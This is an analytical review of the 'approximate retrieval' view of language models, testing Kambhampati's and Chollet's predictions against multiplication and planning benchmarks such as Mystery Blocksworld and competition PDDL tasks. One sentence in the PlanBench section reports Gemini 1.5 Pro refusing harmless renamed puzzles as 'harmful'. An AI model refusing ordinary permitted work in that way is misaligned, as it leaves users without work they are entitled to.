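# The approximate retrieval view of language models: its predictions and the results of reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

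## What the approximate retrieval view says and how its predictions are scored

The approximate retrieval view holds that large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, answer questions by reconstructing and blending patterns from their training text rather than working the problem out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, named the view in 2023. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library and then a researcher at Google, defended a similar view. Both predicted that language models would fail at certain tasks, mainly planning problems and unfamiliar puzzles, and other sceptics made similar predictions about original mathematics. From September 2024, reasoning models, a new kind of model that writes a long stretch of text before answering, did much better on several of these tasks. Researchers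 have since argued about whether these results refute the view.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this across a large part of the text on the internet. When someone uses the finished model, software picks one of the probable next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Developers usually also tune the model to follow instructions. If they stop there, the result is a *plain language model*, the kind that Kambhampati and Chollet had available in 2023.

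### Two pictures of what a model stores

Kambhampati first wrote of "universal approximate retrieval" in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. The revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), explains that a language model can only "probabilistically reconstruct completions for the prompt word by word", whereas a database returns exactly what was put into it. A model is therefore not guaranteed to reproduce even a text that appeared many times in its training data, and it will produce sentences nobody ever wrote. Kambhampati attributes both the inventiveness of these models and their made-up facts to this reconstruction. What he calls principled reasoning often requires search, which involves trying combinations and backtracking from dead ends. He saw nothing in the training or use of language models that would supply it.

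Kambhampati argues that a right answer that comes from spotting a pattern only imitates reasoning, unless the system can also establish from first principles that its guess is correct. He gives the example of the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have revealed something about how they think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Language models have been trained on more of this kind of material than any candidate has read. Kambhampati's group wanted a test that would make memory less useful without changing the logic of a problem, so they replaced the names of the objects and actions in a planning problem and kept everything else the same. Conventional planning software has no trouble with the change, but a system that relies on remembered text should.

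He also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". A classical n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often each candidate followed the exact n−1 words before it. Kambhampati puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at roughly n = 3,001. But hardly any sequence of 3,000 tokens occurs twice anywhere, so a table of counts at that length would be almost entirely empty. A working model therefore needs some rule for contexts that were not in its training data. The n-gram comparison describes the model's input and output but not this rule, and it takes experiments to find out whether the rule amounts to blending or to something more like calculation.

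Chollet's essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, published in his newsletter on October 9, 2023, begins with word2vec, a 2013 Google system that gave each word a vector, a list of numbers that places the word in a space. Words that often occur together ended up close together. Surprisingly, arithmetic also worked in this space. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen", though nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet proposed that language models learn something similar on a much larger scale. In his account, they store facts and also millions of functions that turn one piece of text into another, which he calls *vector programs*.

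In this view, a prompt works like a search query. If a user asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite in the style of" is the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The store is continuous, so slightly different wording leads to a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently. Points between stored programs also return results, which may be useful or nonsense. Chollet presented this as one of several mental models a person might use. A blunter remark from February 2024, recorded on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, is that language models "work via memorization and interpolation".

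On this account, a store of programs cannot write a new one. When Patel pressed him on this point in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet distinguished two things that people call reasoning. The first is fetching a template from memory, filling in the new values and running it. The second is assembling a new program from pieces of old ones when memory holds no template for the problem. Chollet did not mind if people called the first "reasoning", but he denied that language models did the second. His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common in examples online, but would fail at nine. A system with the general algorithm could handle any shift.

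Kambhampati objects that the models do no search and offer no guarantees, while Chollet objects that they cannot adapt to novelty. A system could meet one standard without meeting the other. A model that solved 95% of brand-new puzzles but had no way of checking its own answers would refute Chollet's objection and still fall short of Kambhampati's standard. Traditional planning software meets Kambhampati's standard because it searches systematically and returns only valid plans, but it would not meet Chollet's, since it does only one kind of task. Chollet told Patel he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are truly new relative to its training data. Kambhampati's general thesis is harder to refute with a test score, since no score is a guarantee, but his specific predictions about planning can be tested.

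Patel's best objection was to the word "memorised". Nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra, so he saw no reason to say it of a model with the same ability. Chollet conceded that people also mix memory and reasoning, that most of what they learn at school is memorisation, and that learning addition means memorising an algorithm and reapplying it. I think this concession weakens his position more than was apparent in the conversation.

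If a model can store a complete algorithm, it could add numbers of any length without error and still only be retrieving. Chollet's view, read strictly, allows a model to run a stored algorithm but not to invent one. The cipher prediction also assumes that models mostly store special cases.

### Multiplying longer numbers

Long multiplication consists of multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, shifting the results into place, and adding them with carries. The steps are the same for three-digit and thirty-digit numbers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist interviewed in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, points out that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can multiply ten-digit ones without new lessons.

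Suppose a model has trained on products of numbers with up to three digits. If it blends remembered examples, it should do well on new three-digit pairs, because it has trained on many similar ones, but its accuracy should collapse at four or five digits. If it has learned the procedure, accuracy should fall more gradually, since longer problems only add steps where it can make a mistake. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² one-digit products. If each of those is right 99.9% of the time, and we ignore the additions, the whole answer is right about 99% of the time at three digits (0.999⁹), 92% at nine (0.999⁸¹) and 67% at twenty (0.999⁴⁰⁰). A decline with length is therefore not evidence for retrieval by itself. The length at which accuracy drops and the kinds of wrong answers the model gives are more informative.

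In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran nearly this experiment. GPT-4 without further training got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication pairs, covering sizes up to three digits by three and two by four. The model was almost perfect on held-out pairs of those sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones, even when they trained it on every written step of the long multiplication. They kept training far past the point where scores had levelled off, at a cost of 50,000 dollars for one run, but the model still did not learn the general method. Its partly correct answers also fitted the retrieval account. It tended to correctly produce the leading and final digits, which depend mostly on the leading and final digits of the two inputs, and to miss the middle digits, which take the full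 calculation.

This result supports the view about as clearly as any result could, but it concerns one model and one way of training it. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small models, with two to twelve layers, that stayed below 1% on four-digit multiplication under standard training. According to a companion University of Chicago article, one addition to the training raised the two-layer model to 99%, and the researchers found that the model was storing partial products and retrieving them when needed. This is a procedure in the ordinary sense of the word, so the earlier failure came from the training rather than from a limit of the architecture.

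Model size also seems to matter. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that the small Qwen2.5 models do clearly better on products that appear in the training text, as retrieval predicts. The larger ones have more trouble with carrying, and their answers are more often off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, a mistake people also make when multiplying on paper. This is indirect evidence that the larger models use a method like long multiplication.

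Other errors fit neither explanation well. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 products to five small models, which had to answer without showing any working. Google's Gemma got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, but only 0.8% when one had three digits and the other four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B did better, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Neither remembered products nor careless long multiplication would obviously produce that pattern. The Llama and Gemma models did not show it, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

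### How developers train a reasoning model

All of those models answered directly or imitated worked steps that someone else had supplied. A *reasoning model* gets further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of showing the model what to write. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI hid most of the text that o1 wrote before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its own model, R1, which it described in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI and colleagues, 2025) reported performance comparable to o1's and explained the training method.

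*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how reasoning models are trained. Developers start with a plain language model and collect questions whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model writes several attempts at each question. Each attempt consists of *intermediate tokens*, often called a chain of thought, followed by a marked final answer. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all*). Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats. The checker does not test whether the intermediate tokens make sense. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only this method. For R1, it added data and filtering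 to make the text easier to read.

Training can reinforce correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them. If a model solves a problem once in fifty tries, 64 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 73% of the time. At a success rate of one in a million, 64 attempts will almost never include one, so the checker has nothing to reward. Kambhampati and colleagues emphasize this dependence, and it affects what they think the training achieves.

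In one experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model was first trained on multiplication examples, of which only a minority, 10% or 25% in some runs, included the written steps. Its most probable answer was nearly always wrong. Yet in some runs, sampling, which allows less probable continuations, produced correct answers about as often as worked examples had occurred in training. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on the most probable answer from about 0 to 100%. Evidently the model had already learned the written method before reinforcement learning but seldom used it.

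Commercial models show a similar gap. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The model got 14.2% right with minimal reasoning, using 21 tokens per problem, and 97.8% right at the high setting, using 8,749. They forbade calculators and other tools but could not check this inside OpenAI's system, so they treat the scores as upper bounds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less, rising from 20.6% to 42.2%. A defender of the retrieval view can answer that each small step in those thousands of tokens is itself a retrieved pattern. That may be true, and people retrieve their times tables too. The dispute is over what puts the steps in the right order on a problem nobody has written out before.

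### Scoring a prediction

With this much room for reinterpretation, a prediction has to be pinned down before anyone compares it with a result. Scoring one takes five entries:

- the wording of the claim and its date, from the proponent's own writing or speech;
- the kind of system it covered, whether a plain language model, a reasoning model, or a model with an outside checker;
- the outcome that it ruled out;
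- the result;
- the verdict.

Each claim that excludes some outcome gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if researchers tested a system that the claim covered and the excluded outcome did not occur. It *failed* if the outcome did occur in such a system. It *held for the models of its day but not for later ones* if, for example, it correctly said that GPT-4 could not do something that a successor can do. It is *not tested* if nobody has run the experiment, or if the result depends on training data that the developer keeps secret. "Language models do not really reason" gets no verdict until someone specifies what outcome it excludes.

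The entry for the kind of system is the hardest to settle. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that a model like R1 has the same architecture as any other language model and runs in the same way, with only its probabilities changed. But in December 2024 Willison doubted that OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, still qualified as a language model. If architecture is the criterion, a claim about language models in general should cover R1. It would still be unfair to read a 2023 report on GPT-4 as a forecast about a training method that its author had not seen.

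The exact wording of a prediction matters because slogans spread more widely than the full statements. One listing of the Patel interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), carries the headline "LLMs won't lead to AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. In the interview Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year on ARC, his collection of puzzles, but he said that it might happen. If it did happen without training that anticipated the test, he thought AGI would quite possibly be on track. He made no flat claim of "never" there for a high ARC score to refute. Kambhampati made both narrow and broad claims. His 2023 column said that nothing in his group's studies showed GPT-4 "generating executable plans autonomously", a claim limited to one model working without outside help. The same column ended by saying that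 nothing he had read, verified or done gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan in the normal sense of those words. The slogan that critics quote, "LLMs can't plan", begins the title of a 2024 paper from his group.

Exceptions count if the proponent stated them in advance, as Chollet and Kambhampati did. Chollet said in June 2024 that training on millions of ARC-like puzzles would be memorisation, whatever the score. Kambhampati allowed in 2023 that more training on planning problems might well raise performance, but said this would merely turn planning into retrieval. Because of these exceptions, accuracy alone can't show whether a model is retrieving, and another test, such as renaming, is needed.

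Two statements about multiplication show how the rule works. In an interview in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (November 7, 2024), Deng said that o1 struggled with numbers beyond nine digits, while the plain model GPT-4o struggled at four. This statement covers a reasoning model and rules out reliable multiplication of longer numbers. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on numbers whose lengths Kreitner and colleagues had spread evenly up to their limit, and a model that broke down after nine digits could not have scored so high. Deng's observation therefore held for the models of its time but not for later ones. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that a language model trained on problems of a certain size, such as multiplications, quickly loses its ability to guess well on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment supports this for a plain model, but the claim is untested for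 GPT-5 because outsiders do not know which sizes OpenAI trained it on.

The result also needs checking. In an informal test from May 2025, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) found no model that could solve the hardest item, a nine-digit multiplication. In a June 2026 update, three newer models got all 35 of their multiplications right, including that one. But the update also corrected the answer key, which JavaScript had rounded in the earlier run, so some older models may have failed only because the expected answer was wrong.

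## Planning with renamed blocks

From 2022 to 2024, Kambhampati's group argued in a series of papers that language models cannot plan. They defined planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a given goal, using a list of actions with exact rules. Other researchers had reported that language models planned well, but mostly on household chores and similar everyday tasks. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) objected that planning is hard to tell from retrieval on such tasks, because a model that lists the steps for making tea may only be repeating the many descriptions of tea-making in its training text.

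Renaming the objects and actions removes the cues that would help a model retrieve a plan. For example, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) note in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that in ordinary language "picking up" an object usually comes before "holding" it. A model can exploit that pattern without working out what the rules allow. Renaming should therefore sharply lower the score of a model that retrieves, but not of one that plans.

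### The same plan under two sets of names

Blocksworld is a standard toy problem in planning research. Blocks stand on a table or on top of each other, and a single hand moves them. It can hold only one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. A block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

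Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six steps and puts B on C before putting A on B. Putting A on B right after taking C off A would achieve half of the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again before it could move B onto C.

The group's renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, also changes the names of the facts. A block with nothing on top has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and a block in the hand has "pain". When the hand is empty, there is "harmony", and a block that sits on another one "craves" it. In the same problem's starting state, C now craves A, A and B have planet, B and C have province, and there is harmony. The goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C.

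The prompt states every rule in the new words. For example, the solver can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of that object and "harmony" is true. Attacking makes these three facts false and makes "pain" true of the object.

| Step | Ordinary names | Renamed | Facts that the renamed step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | C craves A, province C, harmony |
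| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | pain C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | province B, planet B, harmony |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | province C, pain B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | province A, planet A, harmony |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | province B, pain A |

Feasting C from A gives C pain and gives A province. Succumbing C then removes the pain, restores harmony, and gives C both province and planet. The preconditions of every later step are met in the same way. After step 6, A craves B and B craves C, and the six moves have solved both problems.

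### PlanBench and its scores

PlanBench, the group's test suite, generates random problems in a formal planning language and turns them into English with templates. It then translates the model's answer back into the formal language, and a validator program executes the plan one action at a time to check that every action is legal and that the goal holds at the end. Any plan that works counts as correct. In the PlanBench paper's example, GPT-4 passed with a six-step plan that moved one block unnecessarily, although four steps would have been enough. If the software cannot extract a plan from the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

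The group kept testing new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps, and on 600 renamed copies. The DeepSeek R1 scores below come from Kambhampati and colleagues, and the rest come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The prompts contained no solved example. Fast Downward is a conventional planning program.

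| System | Ordinary names | Renamed | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.16% | $1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not listed |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | $42.12 |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | $3.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% | $2.07 |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | almost nothing |

GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems (35%, though the paper prints 34.6%) and one renamed problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best plain language model on ordinary names, solved five renamed problems. Adding a solved example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the renamed problems to 4.3%, but no plain model in the comparison reached 5% on them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems, describing them as harmful.

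The group also gave GPT-4 a dictionary in which "province" means that nothing is on top of a block, "attack" means picking one up, and so on. They suggested translating the problem into blocks, solving it and translating the answer back. GPT-4 scored 10%, but it should have come close to its ordinary score if the strange words had been the only obstacle.

In September 2024, o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 317 of the 600 renamed problems. DeepSeek R1 later solved 256. It cost about a twentieth as much as o1-preview and hardly more than GPT-4.

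The renamed problems had been public for some time, so o1's developers might have trained it on them. To check for this, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati replaced the names with random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". o1-preview still solved 37.3%, whereas earlier models had solved none. The researchers also changed the prompt format, so the strings alone may not explain the drop from 52.8%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer study of o1, found that o1-mini solved only 3.5% of the random-string problems. It also tested o1-preview on Logistics, a set of package delivery problems, where the model solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with new ones.

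In their September 2024 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the plain models' performance on renamed problems "betrays their essentially approximate retrieval nature". They described o1 as a system that seemed to have been trained to be an "approximate reasoner". But they did not specify how large a drop indicates retrieval. Renaming lowered o1-preview's success rate by 45 percentage points and GPT-4's by about 34. o1-preview still kept 54% of its successes, while GPT-4 kept less than 1%. The share kept is the fairer measure, because GPT-4 had much less to lose. However, o1-preview's result fits neither of the outcomes that the test was built to separate, because it kept only about half of its successes.

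### Renaming a quarter of the names at a time

PlanBench replaces all the names at once. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi replaced them in steps in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They gave one model the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless labels, and used a simulator to check the plans. The share of valid plans was 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. The model never declined to answer. With names replaced, it made more mistakes in writing down actions and chose more actions that the rules did not allow.

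The experiment used Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models often use ten times as many on a renamed problem. The experiment therefore tested a kind of model whose weakness on renamed problems was already well documented, and Debnath and colleagues make no claim about the strongest models.

Forty problems is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, running from 52% to 80% with ordinary names and from 26% to 55% with all names replaced. Each test used the same problems, so the comparison is probably somewhat stronger than the intervals suggest.

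In an appendix, the same model solved 30% of problems with ordinary names and 35% with new ones on two other sets of 40 problems. Changing the set of problems changed its score with ordinary names by 37.5 points, more than renaming had, and the effect of renaming disappeared. Debnath and colleagues say they have no explanation.

The 40% score on fully renamed problems is surprisingly high for a plain model, but the problems were easier than PlanBench's. Half of the problems in the pool could be solved in four steps or fewer, and 15 of the 126 started with the goal already met. The experiment is reasonable evidence that changing the names alone affects this model's performance, but I would not use it to estimate the size of the effect in other models.

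### Do odd names hurt people too?

A drop in scores after renaming does not necessarily show retrieval, because odd wording makes problems harder for people too. The renamed column in the table above contains all the necessary information, but someone reading it without the ordinary column can easily forget what "province" stands for. If they made more mistakes on the renamed version, that would not show that they had been reciting Blocksworld plans from memory. These studies report no human scores on renamed problems, so nobody knows how large a drop to expect from a solver that does reason.

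The group can reply that renaming does not affect a classical planner. Fast Downward solves all 600 problems under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each. This shows that renaming leaves the planning problem itself as hard as before. It does not really answer the objection, though, because Fast Downward never has to interpret a word. A solver that reads English could have a sound method and still be confused by the vocabulary. The dictionary experiment is a better reply. A person with the key on the same page would probably recover most of the lost score, and GPT-4 did not.

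Later experiments on reasoning models examined which new names make the problems hardest. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, on 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of new names. The model solved 96% of the problems with ordinary names and 35% with one of the renamed sets. Across all the renamed sets, its score ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they were unrelated. So the model has trouble with misleading meanings as well as missing cues. A retriever would have this problem, since the words would call up text about gardening, but a person might be distracted in much the same way.

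Their measurements inside the model are more informative. A language model represents each word as a vector, and Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked the vectors for the four actions while QwQ-32B worked. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, so they increasingly reflected what the action does in the problem. When the researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%. The model was evidently working out what each action does and using the result, which is hard to describe as reconstructing remembered text.

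The plain model from which Alibaba built QwQ-32B showed almost the same shift when it processed QwQ's intermediate tokens. This suggests that the plain model could already give a word a new meaning, and that training for reasoning taught it to write the long working in which that ability becomes useful.

Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent new vocabularies for planning problems, rewarding it when a reasoning model's plan failed. A conventional solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. On Blocksworld, a 2025 update of DeepSeek R1 solved 89% of problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's names. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 92%, 44% and 40%, respectively.

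They also asked R1 to work out what the misleading names stood for. It mostly succeeded, and then planned well with the recovered names. The detailed results for this step come from a simpler task, in which an agent walks across a grid to an object, but the Blocksworld results were similar, with a few more translation errors. GPT-4 had failed even when given the dictionary, although it had to translate and plan in a single answer. R1 could write the dictionary itself and use it, but often didn't unless asked. R1 seems to use this ability unreliably rather than lack it.

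Renaming also has a weakness as a test, because renamed problems can end up in training data too. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used random strings as names, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. They concluded that some version of Mystery Blocksworld had been in its training data. They saw this recognition only with random strings, which the o1 study had used to guard against contamination.

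### Newer models and the verdict

The scores for newer models come from other samples and are less consistent. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran models three times on 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems without tools. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. The low score is odd because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% across four PlanBench tests on which GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. GPT-5.4 probably ran with little or no reasoning.

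The grading is a bigger problem. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan instead of running the plan through a validator. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Mystery Blocksworld score varied by 6 points. That variation is too small to explain a gap between 97% and 50%, but this kind of grader can also make the same mistake every time.

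Other tests gave broadly similar results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the plain model GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed problems from planning competitions, while GPT-5 solved 152, compared with the 205 it solved under ordinary names. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues removed the vocabulary of blocks and presented the towers as an abstract graph. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plans for large problems, but in most of their tests it began to fail at smaller sizes than it did with blocks.

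Plain models have improved as well. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of Kharlapenko and colleagues' four-block problems when the problems used ordinary names and 18% when they used new ones. The first score alone would have looked like strong evidence of planning.

Kambhampati's group never said what score would refute their claim that language models cannot plan. But their main evidence was that models solved almost no renamed problems, so a model that solves a large share of them counts against the claim. On that reading, the claim held for the models available when it was made but not for later ones. One could exempt o1 and R1 as a new kind of system, as the group did with o1 at first, but then the claim no longer covers the models that people mostly use for such problems.

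The September 2024 paper also contains a more careful statement, that "planning cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". This report does not judge that statement, because no one can tell from a score whether a model that succeeds is retrieving. The weaker prediction, that new names lower a model's score, has held for nearly every model that researchers tested on the same problems under both sets of names, including the reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash may be the first exception, if a validator confirms its score of 97%.

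## Planning at competition level

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are very small. Planning researchers compare their own programs on much larger tasks, many from the International Planning Competition. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on such tasks in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. In 2026 they added newer models and retitled the study *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

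### The 360 tasks

Classical planners take problems written in PDDL, a formal language. A domain file lists the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes. A task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, with roughly the same range of sizes as in the competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. In Miconic, an elevator carries up to 470 passengers to their floors. Childsnack involves making sandwiches for up to 284 children, some of whom have allergies.

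Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the two files, a short checklist, and solved examples from two other domains. A validator then checked every plan. The classical planners, LAMA and the newer Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task. LAMA has been a standard point of comparison since 2010. It searches through the situations that actions can lead to, prioritizing them using *landmarks*, which are facts that must become true at some point in every solution.

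The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of all the names.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | unaffected | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| LAMA | 204 | unaffected | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

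GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more of the 360 tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and a second run might reverse that lead. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is far too large for a rerun to reverse. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 within four months of each other in 2025, and GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1.

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. One illegal step invalidates a plan, so a model needs about a 99.86% chance of getting each step right to have an even chance of finishing a 500-step plan. LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 steps, and the largest task had 477 blocks. Bohnet and colleagues mistakenly credit the models with plans that long, for tasks that large.

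### Equal totals from different tasks

The table below shows the results for each domain from the first version of the study. The first number is for ordinary names and the second is for random ones. LAMA's score is the same for both.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
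| Floortile | 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |

GPT-5 and LAMA have nearly the same total, but GPT-5 is ahead by 50 tasks in two domains and behind by 49 in five others. Its best domain is Spanner, in which an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. The simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way works for tasks of any size. LAMA has no such rule and has to search, and it solved only a third of these tasks. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a solver has to look ahead. LAMA did better there than every model in the table. Whether a domain has a simple rule does not fully explain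 GPT-5's results, since Miconic also has one (carry the passengers one at a time) and GPT-5 missed ten of its tasks.

If the models mostly follow simple rules, they may be planning without much search. An experiment by Bohnet and colleagues also suggests this. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to build a tower from blocks buried in other towers. When each tower held no more than one of the wanted blocks, the model could clear whatever lay on top and stack the block it needed. When each tower held two, that method became inefficient. The model still found valid plans about 58% of the time, but the share of problems it solved in the fewest possible steps fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues also state that the model's successful plans were always optimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%. They conclude that the model has learned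 one good strategy and falls back on a worse one when the first doesn't fit. Chollet could call such a strategy a stored program, though the model carries it out correctly over very long plans.

In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 wanted blocks, while LAMA's limit was about 25. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, so Corrêa and colleagues' 30-minute comparison is fairer.

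### Recognising a domain without its names

Random names do not hide a domain's structure, so a model can still recognise a familiar puzzle, as QwQ-32B did with Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate tokens show that it recognised four of the eight renamed domains. For those four, a defender of the retrieval view can say that the model identified the puzzle and then recalled how to solve it.

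The model never identified the other four domains in its intermediate tokens. With random names, its score fell from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the unrecognised ones, so it kept 93% and 95% of its successes. If recognition explained why the model did so well with random names, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

The comparison has weaknesses. A net loss of seven can result from larger changes in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's net loss of nine, for example, came from losing 32 tasks in four domains and gaining 23 in the other four. A model might also use a familiar structure without writing that it recognised it. All eight domains were also public before the experiment.

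Even so, the result rules out the simplest kind of retrieval, because Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot have recalled finished plans for hundreds of newly generated tasks with random names. It also probably did not rely on looking up a known method for each domain, since it did well on the four it did not identify. It may still have used a general technique learned in training, such as keeping a list of the current facts and updating it after every action. But LAMA also runs a stored algorithm, so if using such a technique counts as retrieval, LAMA's planning does too.

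In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) devised the renaming scheme that Corrêa and colleagues used, which turns a fact like "at dog kitchen" into "p2 o1 o3". They asked language models to write Python programs that would solve any task in a domain. To their surprise, the programs sometimes worked better when the models were given the meaningless names. They think this challenges the idea that models rely on word meanings and memorised solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher scores on renamed Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport tasks fit that finding, but the model attempted each task only once, so some of the gain is probably luck.

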